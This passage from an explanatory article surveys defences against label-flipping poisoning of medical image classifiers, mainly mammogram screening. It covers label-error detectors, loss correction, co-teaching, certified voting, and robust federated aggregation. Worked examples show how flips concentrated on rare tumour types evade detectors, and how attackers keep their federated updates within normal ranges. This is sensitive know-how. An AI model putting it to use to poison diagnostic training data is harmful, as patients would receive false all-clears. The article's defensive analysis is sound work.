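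Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method can find the wrong labels exactly, even when the predictions are somewhat inaccurate. The proof does not cover targeted flipping, because it assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, so every cancer must be equally likely to be mislabelled.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Another approach compares each label with those of the most similar examples. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) find the k nearest neighbours of every training example. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a chosen threshold of at least one half, they give the example that label. The procedure can be repeated until no label changes.

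One relabelling procedure was tested on three datasets, using 100 training examples from each and an attack that picked the most damaging labels to flip. One dataset described breast tumours using 30 measurements per case rather than images. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the classifier's error on this dataset by 2.8, and relabelling brought the error back to about its original level. With no attack, the procedure made the classifier slightly worse because it changed some correct labels.

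Paudice and colleagues expect the procedure to change some correct labels where the classes overlap, but they think these errors should affect both classes about equally and so do little harm. That assumption is weak for screening mammograms. A mammogram with a faint tumour resembles far more healthy mammograms than cancerous ones, so most of its neighbours are labelled "non-cancer", and the procedure may change its correct label to match theirs.

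### Results on medical images

Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, tested a method similar to the detector in the worked example. They took 10,788 photographs of the back of the eye, half of them with diabetic eye disease, and flipped 6% of the labels, equally in both directions. They trained a network for eight passes through the images and recorded its loss on each image after every pass. The loss tended to fall steadily on correctly labelled images, but often stayed high or fluctuated on mislabelled ones. An algorithm that sorted the images into two groups by these patterns found 488 of the 648 wrong labels (75.3%) and wrongly flagged 4.9% of the correct ones.

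Half of the 980 flags were right, compared with one in 13 in the worked example, although the two detectors have almost the same sensitivity and specificity. The difference arose because 6% of the eye photographs had wrong labels, compared with 0.5% of the images in the worked example. After the team corrected the flagged labels, a retrained network reached 96.50% accuracy, up from 95.93%. The network trained on perfect labels reached 96.57%.

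Bernhardt and colleagues rank images for re-reading instead of dividing them into two groups. Their score rises when a network's prediction conflicts with the label and falls when the prediction is uncertain, which puts clear mistakes ahead of ambiguous images that would need several opinions. They left out the uncertainty term for chest X-rays, where it made less difference. Readers work down the list until the re-reading budget runs out, reading each image until one label has a majority.

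In a simulation with the 26,684 chest X-rays, using an ordinary network to rank the images for re-reading brought the labels to 90% correct with a third of the re-readings that a random order needed. Across all the experiments, which included everyday photographs, ranking was up to four times as efficient as a random order. But 12.6% of the X-ray labels were wrong at the start, so reaching 90% meant correcting only about a fifth of the errors. These were presumably among the easiest to find, and ranking may save fewer re-readings on the harder ones.

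A third method, ALED, checks labels using the numbers that a network's second-to-last layer produces for each image. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the last layer is most likely to memorise wrong labels, while the layer before it may still separate the true classes. ALED reduces the earlier layer's numbers to a few dimensions, then fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class, using a technique that largely ignores outliers. It flags an image as mislabelled if its numbers are more than twice as likely under the other class's distribution as under that of the class it is labelled as.

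The team flipped 5% of the labels at random in four small medical datasets and ran each experiment three times. The table gives the results for DenseNet121, a network already trained on everyday photographs.

| Dataset | Wrong labels found by ALED | Wrong labels found by confident learning | Share of ALED's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 84.7% | 42.3% | 84.1% |
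| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 90.7% | 28.9% | 96.3% |
| RetinaMNIST (eye photographs) | 46.9% | 14.2% | 32.2% |
| BreastMNIST (breast ultrasound) | 7.4% | 0.0% | 28.6% |

About 27 of BreastMNIST's 546 training labels were wrong, and ALED found an average of two of them. Chaudhry and colleagues think the network had too few images to learn useful features. If it can't tell malignant from benign lumps, their features overlap and a wrong label doesn't stand out. ALED may therefore also work poorly on small mammogram archives, such as the one Zhou and colleagues used.

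Chaudhry and colleagues attribute ALED's lead over confident learning on the chest X-rays mainly to confident learning's strict thresholds, which miss many errors but rarely raise a false alarm (94.2% of its flags were right). The comparison may also have been unfair, because they describe training one network on the mislabelled images and running every method on it, whereas confident learning calls for cross-validation. If that network had memorised some of the wrong labels, confident learning would have missed them.

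When the networks were trained from scratch, confident learning found 67.1% of the wrong labels on the chest X-rays, which fits this suspicion. ALED found 89.6%, but only 57% of the labels it flagged were actually wrong, compared with 96% for confident learning. The choice between the two depends on how much a radiologist's time costs.

Cleaning the labels improved the final classifier. With 10% of the chest X-ray labels wrong, removing the images ALED flagged and retraining cut test errors by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for confident learning. But the flips were random, and Chaudhry and colleagues counted all errors together, so the result doesn't show how many missed cases of pneumonia the cleaning prevented.

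### Faint cancers and flipped cancers

All these detectors look for a mismatch between an image and its label, but a correctly labelled image can produce the same mismatch if it is hard to classify. A faint tumour labelled "cancer" gets a low cancer score, just as a healthy breast mislabelled "cancer" would. Deleting such images would remove the difficult cancers that a classifier most needs to learn from. A harmless lump labelled "non-cancer" gets a high cancer score, as a flipped cancer would, and such lumps account for many of the false flags.

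*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with keeping only images that have a low loss. A strict limit on the loss discards many hard but correctly labelled images, and a loose one keeps many wrong labels. The paper proposes tracking the network's confidence during training, because confidence in a correct label usually rises faster than confidence in any other class, which is usually not the case for a wrong label. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), which deals with medical images, finds that a network's uncertainty at one moment can't separate hard images from mislabelled ones, but that the way it changes during training can help.

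Neither idea helps much with a faint tumour labelled "non-cancer", because the network detects no conflict between the image and the label. Zhang and colleagues missed some diseased eyes labelled healthy, in which the lesions were small or the picture was poor. In one of Bernhardt and colleagues' tests on photographs, 97.5% of the images chosen for re-reading were mislabelled when the errors were random, but only 86.8% were when the chance of an error depended on the image.

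### Why targeted flips can escape

A detector can miss flips concentrated on one tumour type, even if the tumours are easy to see. For example, someone could relabel 60 of the 230 cancers in the invented training set from earlier, either evenly or only among the calcium specks, where 80 of the 100 images show cancer. The table assumes that the network averages over each group, and that an image's neighbours come from its own group and decide its label by simple majority.

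| | 60 flips spread evenly | 60 flips, all in calcium specks |
|---|---|---|
| Images that confident learning lists as suspected cancers | 74 | 10 |
| Flipped cancers among them | 44 | 0 |
| Flipped cancers corrected by nearest neighbours | 44 | 0 |
| Correctly labelled cancers that nearest neighbours change to "non-cancer" | 44 | 80 |

After the targeted flips, the calcium specks have a cancer score of 0.20, below the cancer threshold of 0.61, so confident learning lists none of the flipped cancers as mislabelled. The ten images it does list are correctly labelled harmless findings that look like spiky masses.

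Relabelling by nearest neighbours makes the labels worse. Of the 100 images with calcium specks, 80 are now labelled "non-cancer", so the procedure gives the other 20 cancers that label too. It also relabels the 60 cancers among the doubtful shadows, whose labels the attacker never changed. If the procedure required 85% of the neighbours to agree, it would change neither group, but it would not correct any of the flipped labels.

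Honest mistakes can have the same effect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, found frequent errors in a consistent direction. A model trained on these labels learned the mistakes as if they were correct and was confident in them, so the audit needed human review to measure the error rate. Bernhardt and colleagues also warn that consistent errors may go undetected, and that random selection can work better than their ranking if most labels are wrong.

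### Auditing labels with a network that never learned them

A detector might work better if it uses a network that never trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam (2026) tested this in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, using the label-only backdoor that Jha and colleagues invented. They flipped 3% of the labels in a set of 50,000 everyday photographs in ten classes. In the hardest case, the attack made a network classify 94.7% of dogs as cats when the trigger was present.

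They applied the same nearest-neighbour check to features from several networks and measured its AUC, here the probability that a flipped label looks more suspicious than a correct one. The AUC was 0.546, hardly better than guessing, with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels. It was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network trained on images without labels. The same kind of network as the first, trained on correct labels, gave 0.995, so the first network's features failed because it had learned the wrong labels and, in doing so, moved the flipped dogs in among the cats.

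A higher AUC did not guarantee a safer classifier. Confident learning had a slightly higher AUC than a check that compares each image with the average of every class (0.959 against 0.951). But after each method deleted the same number of images and the network was retrained, the backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time with confident learning and 25.7% with the class-average check. The AUC reflects the whole ranking, but only the top-ranked images are deleted, and confident learning placed fewer of the flipped images there.

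The better check was also easier to evade. It found only 1.4% of the flips chosen by an attacker who knew about it and planned around it, while the plain nearest-neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips.

Dey and Islam also counted how many images an attacker could relabel without the new label conflicting with those of most of their neighbours. No truck could be relabelled as a deer this way, and deleting suspect images removed that backdoor almost completely. In three other pairs of classes, including dogs and cats, some images could be relabelled this way, and the backdoor still worked about a quarter of the time after cleaning. The evidence is thin because only one pair without such images went through the full test, but it suggests that an attacker could relabel many faint tumours without detection, since they look much like healthy tissue.

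The DINOv2 result may not carry over to mammograms. That network classifies the ten types of photograph with 96.3% accuracy, but Dey and Islam warn that its features may not separate the classes in medical scans, which they didn't test. Better features also can't solve the problem when most of the labels in a group are wrong. In the dog experiment, the attacker had relabelled about 28% of the dogs, so a dog's neighbours still mostly had the right label. In the invented training set, 75% of the cancers among the calcium specks were labelled as normal.

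### What a small verified set adds

A few images with confirmed diagnoses can reveal a labelling error that is not visible in the rest of the archive. Suppose a radiologist checks 20 of the 100 images with calcium specks against biopsy results and later records. About 16 turn out to be cancers, but only about four are labelled as cancers. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the radiologist checks the other 80 images too and recovers all 60 flipped cancers, which neither statistical method could do.

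The radiologist has to check that group in the first place, so the verified set needs examples of every kind of tumour and of the harmless findings that resemble them. *SAGE* (2026) uses a few known poisoned images and some verified clean ones to search for the rest of the poison, and its results show that this kind of balance can matter a lot. In tests on photographs, with clean examples drawn evenly from every class, the method recovered most of the poison in three attacks from two known poisoned images, and wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images. When the clean examples were drawn without regard to class, it needed about five known poisoned images and removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean ones. These were not medical images, and the attacks apparently altered the pictures rather than the labels, so the numbers can't be used to predict how the method would perform on mammograms.

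Verified images also help in choosing a detector. Paudice and colleagues used 100 trusted examples to decide how many neighbours to compare, and assumed that the attacker could not alter those examples. To meet the same condition, a hospital would have to take its verified diagnoses from records that the people who prepare the training labels can't edit.

Faint tumours that were overlooked can be added to the verified set only after later records reveal them, which may take years. Rare tumour types are also a problem because an archive may not contain 20 cases to check.

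## Can training be made to withstand wrong labels?

Some wrong labels will get past any check, and Dey and Islam found that catching more of the flipped labels stopped weakening the backdoor after a certain point. Developers can also change the training procedure so that the remaining wrong labels do less harm. All the methods for doing this rely on assumptions about the errors, and flipping the labels of rare cancers violates many of those assumptions.

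### Correcting for a known flip rate

Loss correction uses an estimate of the flip rate to compensate for flipped labels. When only cancers are mislabelled, ordinary training drives an image's score towards (1 − r)η, where r is the flip rate and η is the true probability of cancer. Loss correction multiplies the network's score p by 1 − r before comparing it with the label. Training then drives (1 − r)p towards (1 − r)η, so p approaches η.

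If r, the share of cancers labelled "non-cancer", is 0.3, the penalty becomes −log(0.7p) for images labelled "cancer" and −log(1 − 0.7p) for the rest, where p is the network's score. Suppose ten tumours are so alike that the network scores them all at 0.95, and three of them are labelled "non-cancer". Ordinary training would lower their score to 0.7. With the correction, each wrong label pulls the score down with a force of 0.10 instead of 0.95. The three wrong labels together exert a pull of about 0.30, less than the 0.35 with which the seven right labels pull the score up, so it keeps rising towards 1. An image with a true cancer probability of 0.6 would score 0.42 after ordinary training and 0.6 after corrected training, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it only after corrected training.

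An ideal classifier would make the same decisions if the developer trained it normally and lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35. Either way, the developer needs a good estimate of the flip rate, r. If the developer assumes r is 0.3 but it is really 0.5, the classifier flags only images whose true probability of cancer is above 0.7. If no labels were flipped, it flags every image above 0.35 and raises more false alarms.

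One way to estimate the flip rate r is to average the scores that a classifier gives unmistakable cancers after ordinary training. An average of 0.7 would imply a flip rate of 0.3. According to *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025), real datasets lack reliable examples of this kind. Newer methods such as T-Revision and VolMinNet estimate the rates without them.

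A single flip rate can't describe targeted flipping. In the invented training set where all 60 flips fell on calcium specks, the overall flip rate is 26%. Correcting for that rate raises the specks' score from 0.20 to 0.27, when it should be 0.80. The doubtful shadows' score rises from 0.30 to 0.41, so they still rank above the specks.

The correction also doesn't stop a network from memorising wrong labels, because the penalty on a tumour labelled "non-cancer" is still lowest when its score is 0. Ma and colleagues tested this on images of nine kinds of tissue with a 50% rate of random label errors. T-Revision reached 91% accuracy at its best but averaged only 52% over the last five passes through the data, the same as ordinary training. Ordinary training achieved 93% when the team stopped it early, at the point where accuracy peaked on a separate set of images with equally unreliable labels.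 Early stopping is less promising for targeted flips, because the separate set would contain the same one-sided errors, and accuracy on it could be highest for a network that had learned them.

In an early test of loss correction on mammograms in 2018, Dgani and colleagues added a layer to a network to model the label errors, which Wei and colleagues list as deliberately injected. Ma and colleagues report that this network classified breast microcalcifications better than one trained the standard way, but they don't say how many cancers either network missed.

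### Letting two networks choose the data

Sample selection tries to train only on images whose labels are probably right. Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so images with wrong labels should have a high loss early in training. In co-teaching, the best-known version, two networks train side by side. For each batch, each network picks the images with the lowest loss, and the other trains only on those. Because the two networks start from different random weights, they make somewhat different mistakes, so each is less likely to reinforce its own.

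The developer must set the share of images to discard, normally the estimated share of wrong labels. Suppose a batch of 1,000 mammograms contains ten cancers, three of them labelled "non-cancer". Early in training, the networks have learned little except that cancer is rare, so they give every image a score of about 0.01. An image labelled "non-cancer" then has a loss of 0.01, whether or not it shows a tumour, and one labelled "cancer" has a loss of 4.6. If the developer correctly sets the discard rate at 0.3%, the method discards three correctly labelled cancers and keeps all three wrong labels. At a rate of 1%, it discards all seven correctly labelled cancers, leaving none to learn from.

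The method works better once the networks recognise some tumours, but faint ones are still at risk. The table assumes that obvious tumours score 0.9 and faint ones 0.05.

| Image | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tumour | Cancer | 0.11 |
| Plain tumour | Non-cancer | 2.30 |
| Faint tumour | Cancer | 3.00 |
| Faint tumour | Non-cancer | 0.05 |

Co-teaching would discard the correctly labelled faint tumour before the mislabelled obvious one, and it would be least likely to discard the mislabelled faint one. A developer who knew that the only labelling errors were cancers marked "non-cancer" could keep every image labelled "cancer" in the training data. That would save the correctly labelled faint tumours, but the mislabelled faint ones would still be kept as "non-cancer".

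### A benchmark on medical images

Ma and colleagues compared ten methods on seven medical datasets, none of them mammograms. On the two datasets in the table below, they varied the chance of mislabelling from image to image and chose wrong labels that a network scored as likely. The table shows test accuracy when the developer uses a separate set of unreliable labels to decide when to stop training.

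| Method | Skin lesions, 20% wrong | Skin lesions, 50% wrong | Blood cells, 20% wrong | Blood cells, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6% | 66.5% | 94.5% | 75.2% |
| T-Revision (loss correction) | 71.8% | 35.1% | 93.6% | 62.4% |
| VolMinNet (loss correction) | 71.2% | 35.0% | 96.1% | 72.7% |
| Co-teaching (sample selection) | 74.0% | 66.2% | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| DISC (selection and relabelling) | 80.3% | 68.7% | 98.4% | 89.2% |
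| CDR (limits memorisation) | 82.1% | 67.1% | 95.1% | 77.3% |

Both loss-correction methods assume that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class. That was not the case here, and on skin lesions both methods did much worse than ordinary training. Co-teaching helped a great deal with heavily mislabelled blood cells but lowered accuracy on skin lesions when 20% of the labels were wrong.

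The skin lesion results show the problem with rare classes. At 20% noise, co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two of the seven classes early in training and then recognised no cases of either. The correctly labelled images in those classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the dataset. In Li and Wang's 2026 experiment, co-teaching also failed completely on three rare kinds of skin lesion.

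To isolate the effect of rarity, Ma and colleagues removed images from the tissue dataset until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Co-teaching and DISC still beat ordinary training on overall accuracy but did worse on the rare classes. CDR beat ordinary training in every class. It identifies the weights that matter most for fitting correct labels and holds back updates to the others, without discarding any images.

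The team's own remedy, MedSSL, gives each class its own selection threshold, which should keep rare classes from disappearing. It improved results on datasets with real labelling errors, such as eye photographs first graded by community health workers and later by experts. But none of the benchmark's tests with artificial errors changed labels only from disease to normal. The lowest error rate in those tests was 20%, so they don't show how much accuracy the methods lose when the labels are right.

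### Training against a simulated attacker

Adversarial training normally prepares a network for doctored images. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) adapts the idea to labels. Its method, FLORAL, uses a support vector machine, whose boundary between two classes depends on a limited number of influential training examples. In each round, a simulated attacker finds the most influential examples and flips the labels of a few of them at random. The classifier then takes one training step on the altered labels. Over many rounds, it should become less dependent on any single label.

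The main test used 50,000 film reviews, which the models had to classify as positive or negative. With correct labels, FLORAL, an ordinary support vector machine and the language model RoBERTa all reached 91.1% accuracy, so FLORAL's protection caused no measurable loss of accuracy. After an attack on 40% of the training labels, FLORAL was 86.4% accurate and RoBERTa 77.2%. But the ordinary support vector machine reached 85.8%, so most of FLORAL's advantage over RoBERTa came from the type of classifier, not the adversarial training. Accuracy fell to 70.6% with the method of Paudice and colleagues, which relabels examples using their nearest neighbours.

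FLORAL made more difference on an artificial two-dimensional dataset. With 25% of the labels flipped, it finished at 76.8%, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary support vector machine. The usual kind of adversarial training, which uses altered inputs, hardly helped. A neural network reached 65.5% with it and 64.7% without it. This is evidence that the adversarial training suggested in the FDA's draft guidance would be a poor defence against flipped labels.

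Bal and colleagues also tested handwritten digits, but no medical images. Neither the film reviews nor the digits have a rare class.

### Guarantees from voting

The methods described so far have only been shown to work against the errors their developers tested. Certified methods come with a proof that flipping any set of labels, up to a stated number, cannot change a given prediction. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi get this guarantee by splitting the training set into separate parts, training one classifier on each, and taking a majority vote. Each label is in only one part, so flipping it can change at most one vote.

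Suppose 11 classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 8 to 3 that a mammogram shows cancer. Flipping one training label can change at most one vote, so the prediction is certain to survive any two flips, but a third could reverse it. The rule that assigns images to parts must ignore their labels, or a flip could move an image from one part to another and change two votes. A similar guarantee holds if an attacker adds mislabelled tumour images, since each new image also goes into only one part.

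This count is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that one flipped label is always enough to change a classifier's vote, as *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) explains. If each classifier needed two flipped labels, an attacker would need six flips to change three votes, and the 8-to-3 result would withstand any five flips.

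On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *Deep Partition Aggregation* reports guarantees against more than 300 flipped labels for at least half the test images. This requires splitting the 50,000 training images into over 600 parts, so each part contains only about 80 labelled images. Levine and Feizi reduce this problem with a semi-supervised version, in which the classifiers can also learn from images without using their labels.

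A mammogram archive would have too few cancers to divide this way. Even with a unanimous vote, withstanding 250 flips takes 501 parts. NYU's first training set had 8,193 breasts labelled malignant, so each classifier would learn from about 16 of them. With Zhou and colleagues' much smaller dataset, withstanding only ten flips would take 21 parts, each with about 14 of the women with cancer. Classifiers trained on so few cancers would probably miss many tumours even if every label were right.

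The guarantee also applies to wrong answers. If all 501 classifiers vote "non-cancer" on a faint tumour, flipping 250 labels cannot change the result, but the woman still gets a false all-clear. A hospital would therefore need to know how many cancers the system both detects and certifies. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is right, voting over separate parts of the training data comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. Improving the pretrained networks may therefore help more than improving the voting rule.

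### Guarantees from random flips

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) offer another way to get a guarantee, which is to apply randomised smoothing to the labels. The idea is to flip each training label with a fixed probability, train a classifier, repeat this many times with new random flips, and take the most common answer. Because so many labels are flipped at random, a few deliberate flips make little difference to the result.

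Suppose each label is randomly flipped with probability 0.4. One deliberate flip can make any particular set of noisy labels at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely. If 10% of the classifiers classify a tumour as "non-cancer", one deliberate flip can raise that share to at most 15%, two to 22.5% and three to about 34%. The majority still classify it as "cancer", so no three deliberate flips can change the prediction. A more exact calculation can guarantee the prediction against more flips.

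The extra noise greatly reduces accuracy. According to *Deep Partition Aggregation*, which proposes a competing method, Rosenfeld and colleagues' classifier was less than 60% accurate on handwritten digits even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, it could guarantee that at least half its predictions would stay the same after 175 label flips.

The drawback would be even greater in screening. If 40% of the labels were flipped in a set of 1,000 examinations with ten cancers, about six women with cancer and 396 healthy women would be labelled "cancer". Even a random flip rate of 1% would label about ten healthy women as having cancer, as many as actually have it. At that rate, one deliberate flip could multiply the share of classifiers that are wrong by 99, so the guarantee would cover a single flip only if that share were below about 0.5%.

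### One hospital among ten

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared classifier without giving each other their images. In each round, a central server sends the current model to every hospital, each hospital trains it on its own images and returns the changes, and the server averages them into a new model for the next round (Nazir and Kaleem, 2023, *Federated Learning for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Neural Networks*). In one project Nazir and Kaleem review, classifiers of breast density trained this way did 6.3% better on average than those trained at a single hospital.

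The arrangement protects privacy, but it also prevents anyone outside a hospital from comparing its labels with its images. Suppose one of the model's weights starts a round at 3.0. Nine hospitals with correct labels return 3.1, and a tenth that has labelled all its cancers "non-cancer" returns 2.0. The average is 2.99, so the weight moves slightly in the wrong direction, and all ten hospitals receive the result.

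The honest hospitals' updates counteract the poisoned ones in every round. If all ten hospitals have similar numbers of cancers, the long-run effect should roughly resemble a flip rate of 10% in a pooled archive. With a threshold of 0.5, an ideal classifier would miss only cancers whose true probability is below 0.56, compared with 0.5 without the flipped labels. The effect is worse for a rare tumour type that the tenth hospital sees more often than the others. If it holds 60 of the 100 examples, the flip rate for that type is 60%, and the classifier would flag no tumours of that type.

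The effect of flipped labels also depends on how the server weights the hospitals. Some servers weight them by the size of their training sets, and others weight them equally (Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues, 2022, *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging*). With equal weights, flipping 20 cancers at a small clinic could have as much effect as flipping 500 at a large hospital.

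In split federated learning, each hospital runs only the first layers of the network and a server runs the rest. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, tested label flipping in such a system on recordings of five types of heartbeat, shared among five simulated hospitals. When two of the five gave all their recordings the same label, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 26.5%. When the two relabelled only one type of heartbeat as another, accuracy fell to 82.6%, or to 75.5% if they chose the most dissimilar type as the false label.

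Zahir-Ismail and Shukla acknowledge that the smaller falls may hide severe damage to one type of heartbeat. They suggest several defences but test none. In their system, hospitals send the server the labels along with the output of the first layers. A server could therefore at least detect a screening centre that never reports a cancer, though not one that labels a few cancers as normal.

### Giving outliers less weight

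Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. The simplest rule takes the median, which is 3.1 in the example with ten hospitals. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum, another common rule, uses only the update closest to the others.

Alkhunaizi and colleagues proposed distance-based outlier suppression. The server measures how far apart each pair of updates is, in size and in direction, and gives each hospital an outlier score. A hospital's weight in the average shrinks exponentially as its score rises. If nine hospitals had a score of 1 and the tenth a score of 5, the tenth would get about 0.2% of the weight instead of 10%, and the average in the example would be almost exactly 3.1.

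They tested the rule on 191,456 chest X-rays divided equally among ten simulated hospitals. The table gives the average AUC over all rounds of training.

| Rule | No attack | One hospital flips labels | Two flip labels, two send random noise | Four send random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
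| Krum | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Outlier suppression | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Outlier suppression did not lower the AUC when all the hospitals were honest, whereas Krum lowered it by 0.04. But the plain average did just as well as outlier suppression against label flipping alone. The collapse in the mixed attack can't be attributed to flipped labels, because random noise alone causes the same collapse.

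The AUC in the table is also an average over 13 conditions. If the flips lowered the AUC for just one condition by 0.13, the average would fall by only 0.01. Alkhunaizi and colleagues say that label flipping affects the targeted class, but they concentrated on attacks that harm the whole model. They describe the flip as changing class label 0 to 1, which doesn't sound like relabelling a disease as normal.

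When they distributed 10,015 images of skin lesions unevenly among the hospitals, the AUC stayed at about 0.70 with up to half the hospitals faulty, then fell to 0.55 with 60% faulty. But the faulty hospitals in the skin experiments sent random noise or rescaled updates, not updates from training on flipped labels. Random updates differ from one another and from the honest ones, so they are easy to detect. Five hospitals that had all flipped the same tumour type would send similar updates, and the server could not use distances alone to identify the honest half.

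Attackers can also prepare for this kind of defence. *DISBELIEVE* (2023) reports that distance-based rules failed on three public medical datasets when attackers kept their updates within the normal range of distances.

### Honest hospitals with unusual patients

An honest hospital may send an unusual update because its patients or equipment are unusual, as at a centre that specialises in a rare cancer. If the server gives that centre's update less weight, the shared model loses many of the correctly labelled cases that would have protected it against flipped labels for that cancer at other hospitals. But a hospital that flips only a few rare cancers changes a tiny share of its labels, so its update may look normal.

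Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) take up this objection in *GShield*. They argue that natural differences between hospitals make simple distance rules unreliable, so the server should first learn what variation is normal. In the opening rounds, it groups the updates by direction, treats the largest group as trustworthy, and records how much the updates in that group differ. In later rounds, it accepts only updates within that range. They report that this raised accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65% on tabular and image data.

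This is a reasonable reply for hospitals that differ moderately, but a very unusual hospital might never be part of the largest group. The method also assumes no attackers in the opening rounds. That may hold if an intruder arrives later, but flipped labels can be in a hospital's archive long before training starts, especially if they are honest mistakes. The server would then learn to treat that hospital's updates as part of the normal range.

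A rule that compares hospitals cannot detect an error they all share, such as assuming that a patient who had no biopsy has no cancer. The server could instead test each update on its own set of verified cancers of each tumour type, but it would need enough cases of the rare types, which are the ones the hospitals collaborated to find.
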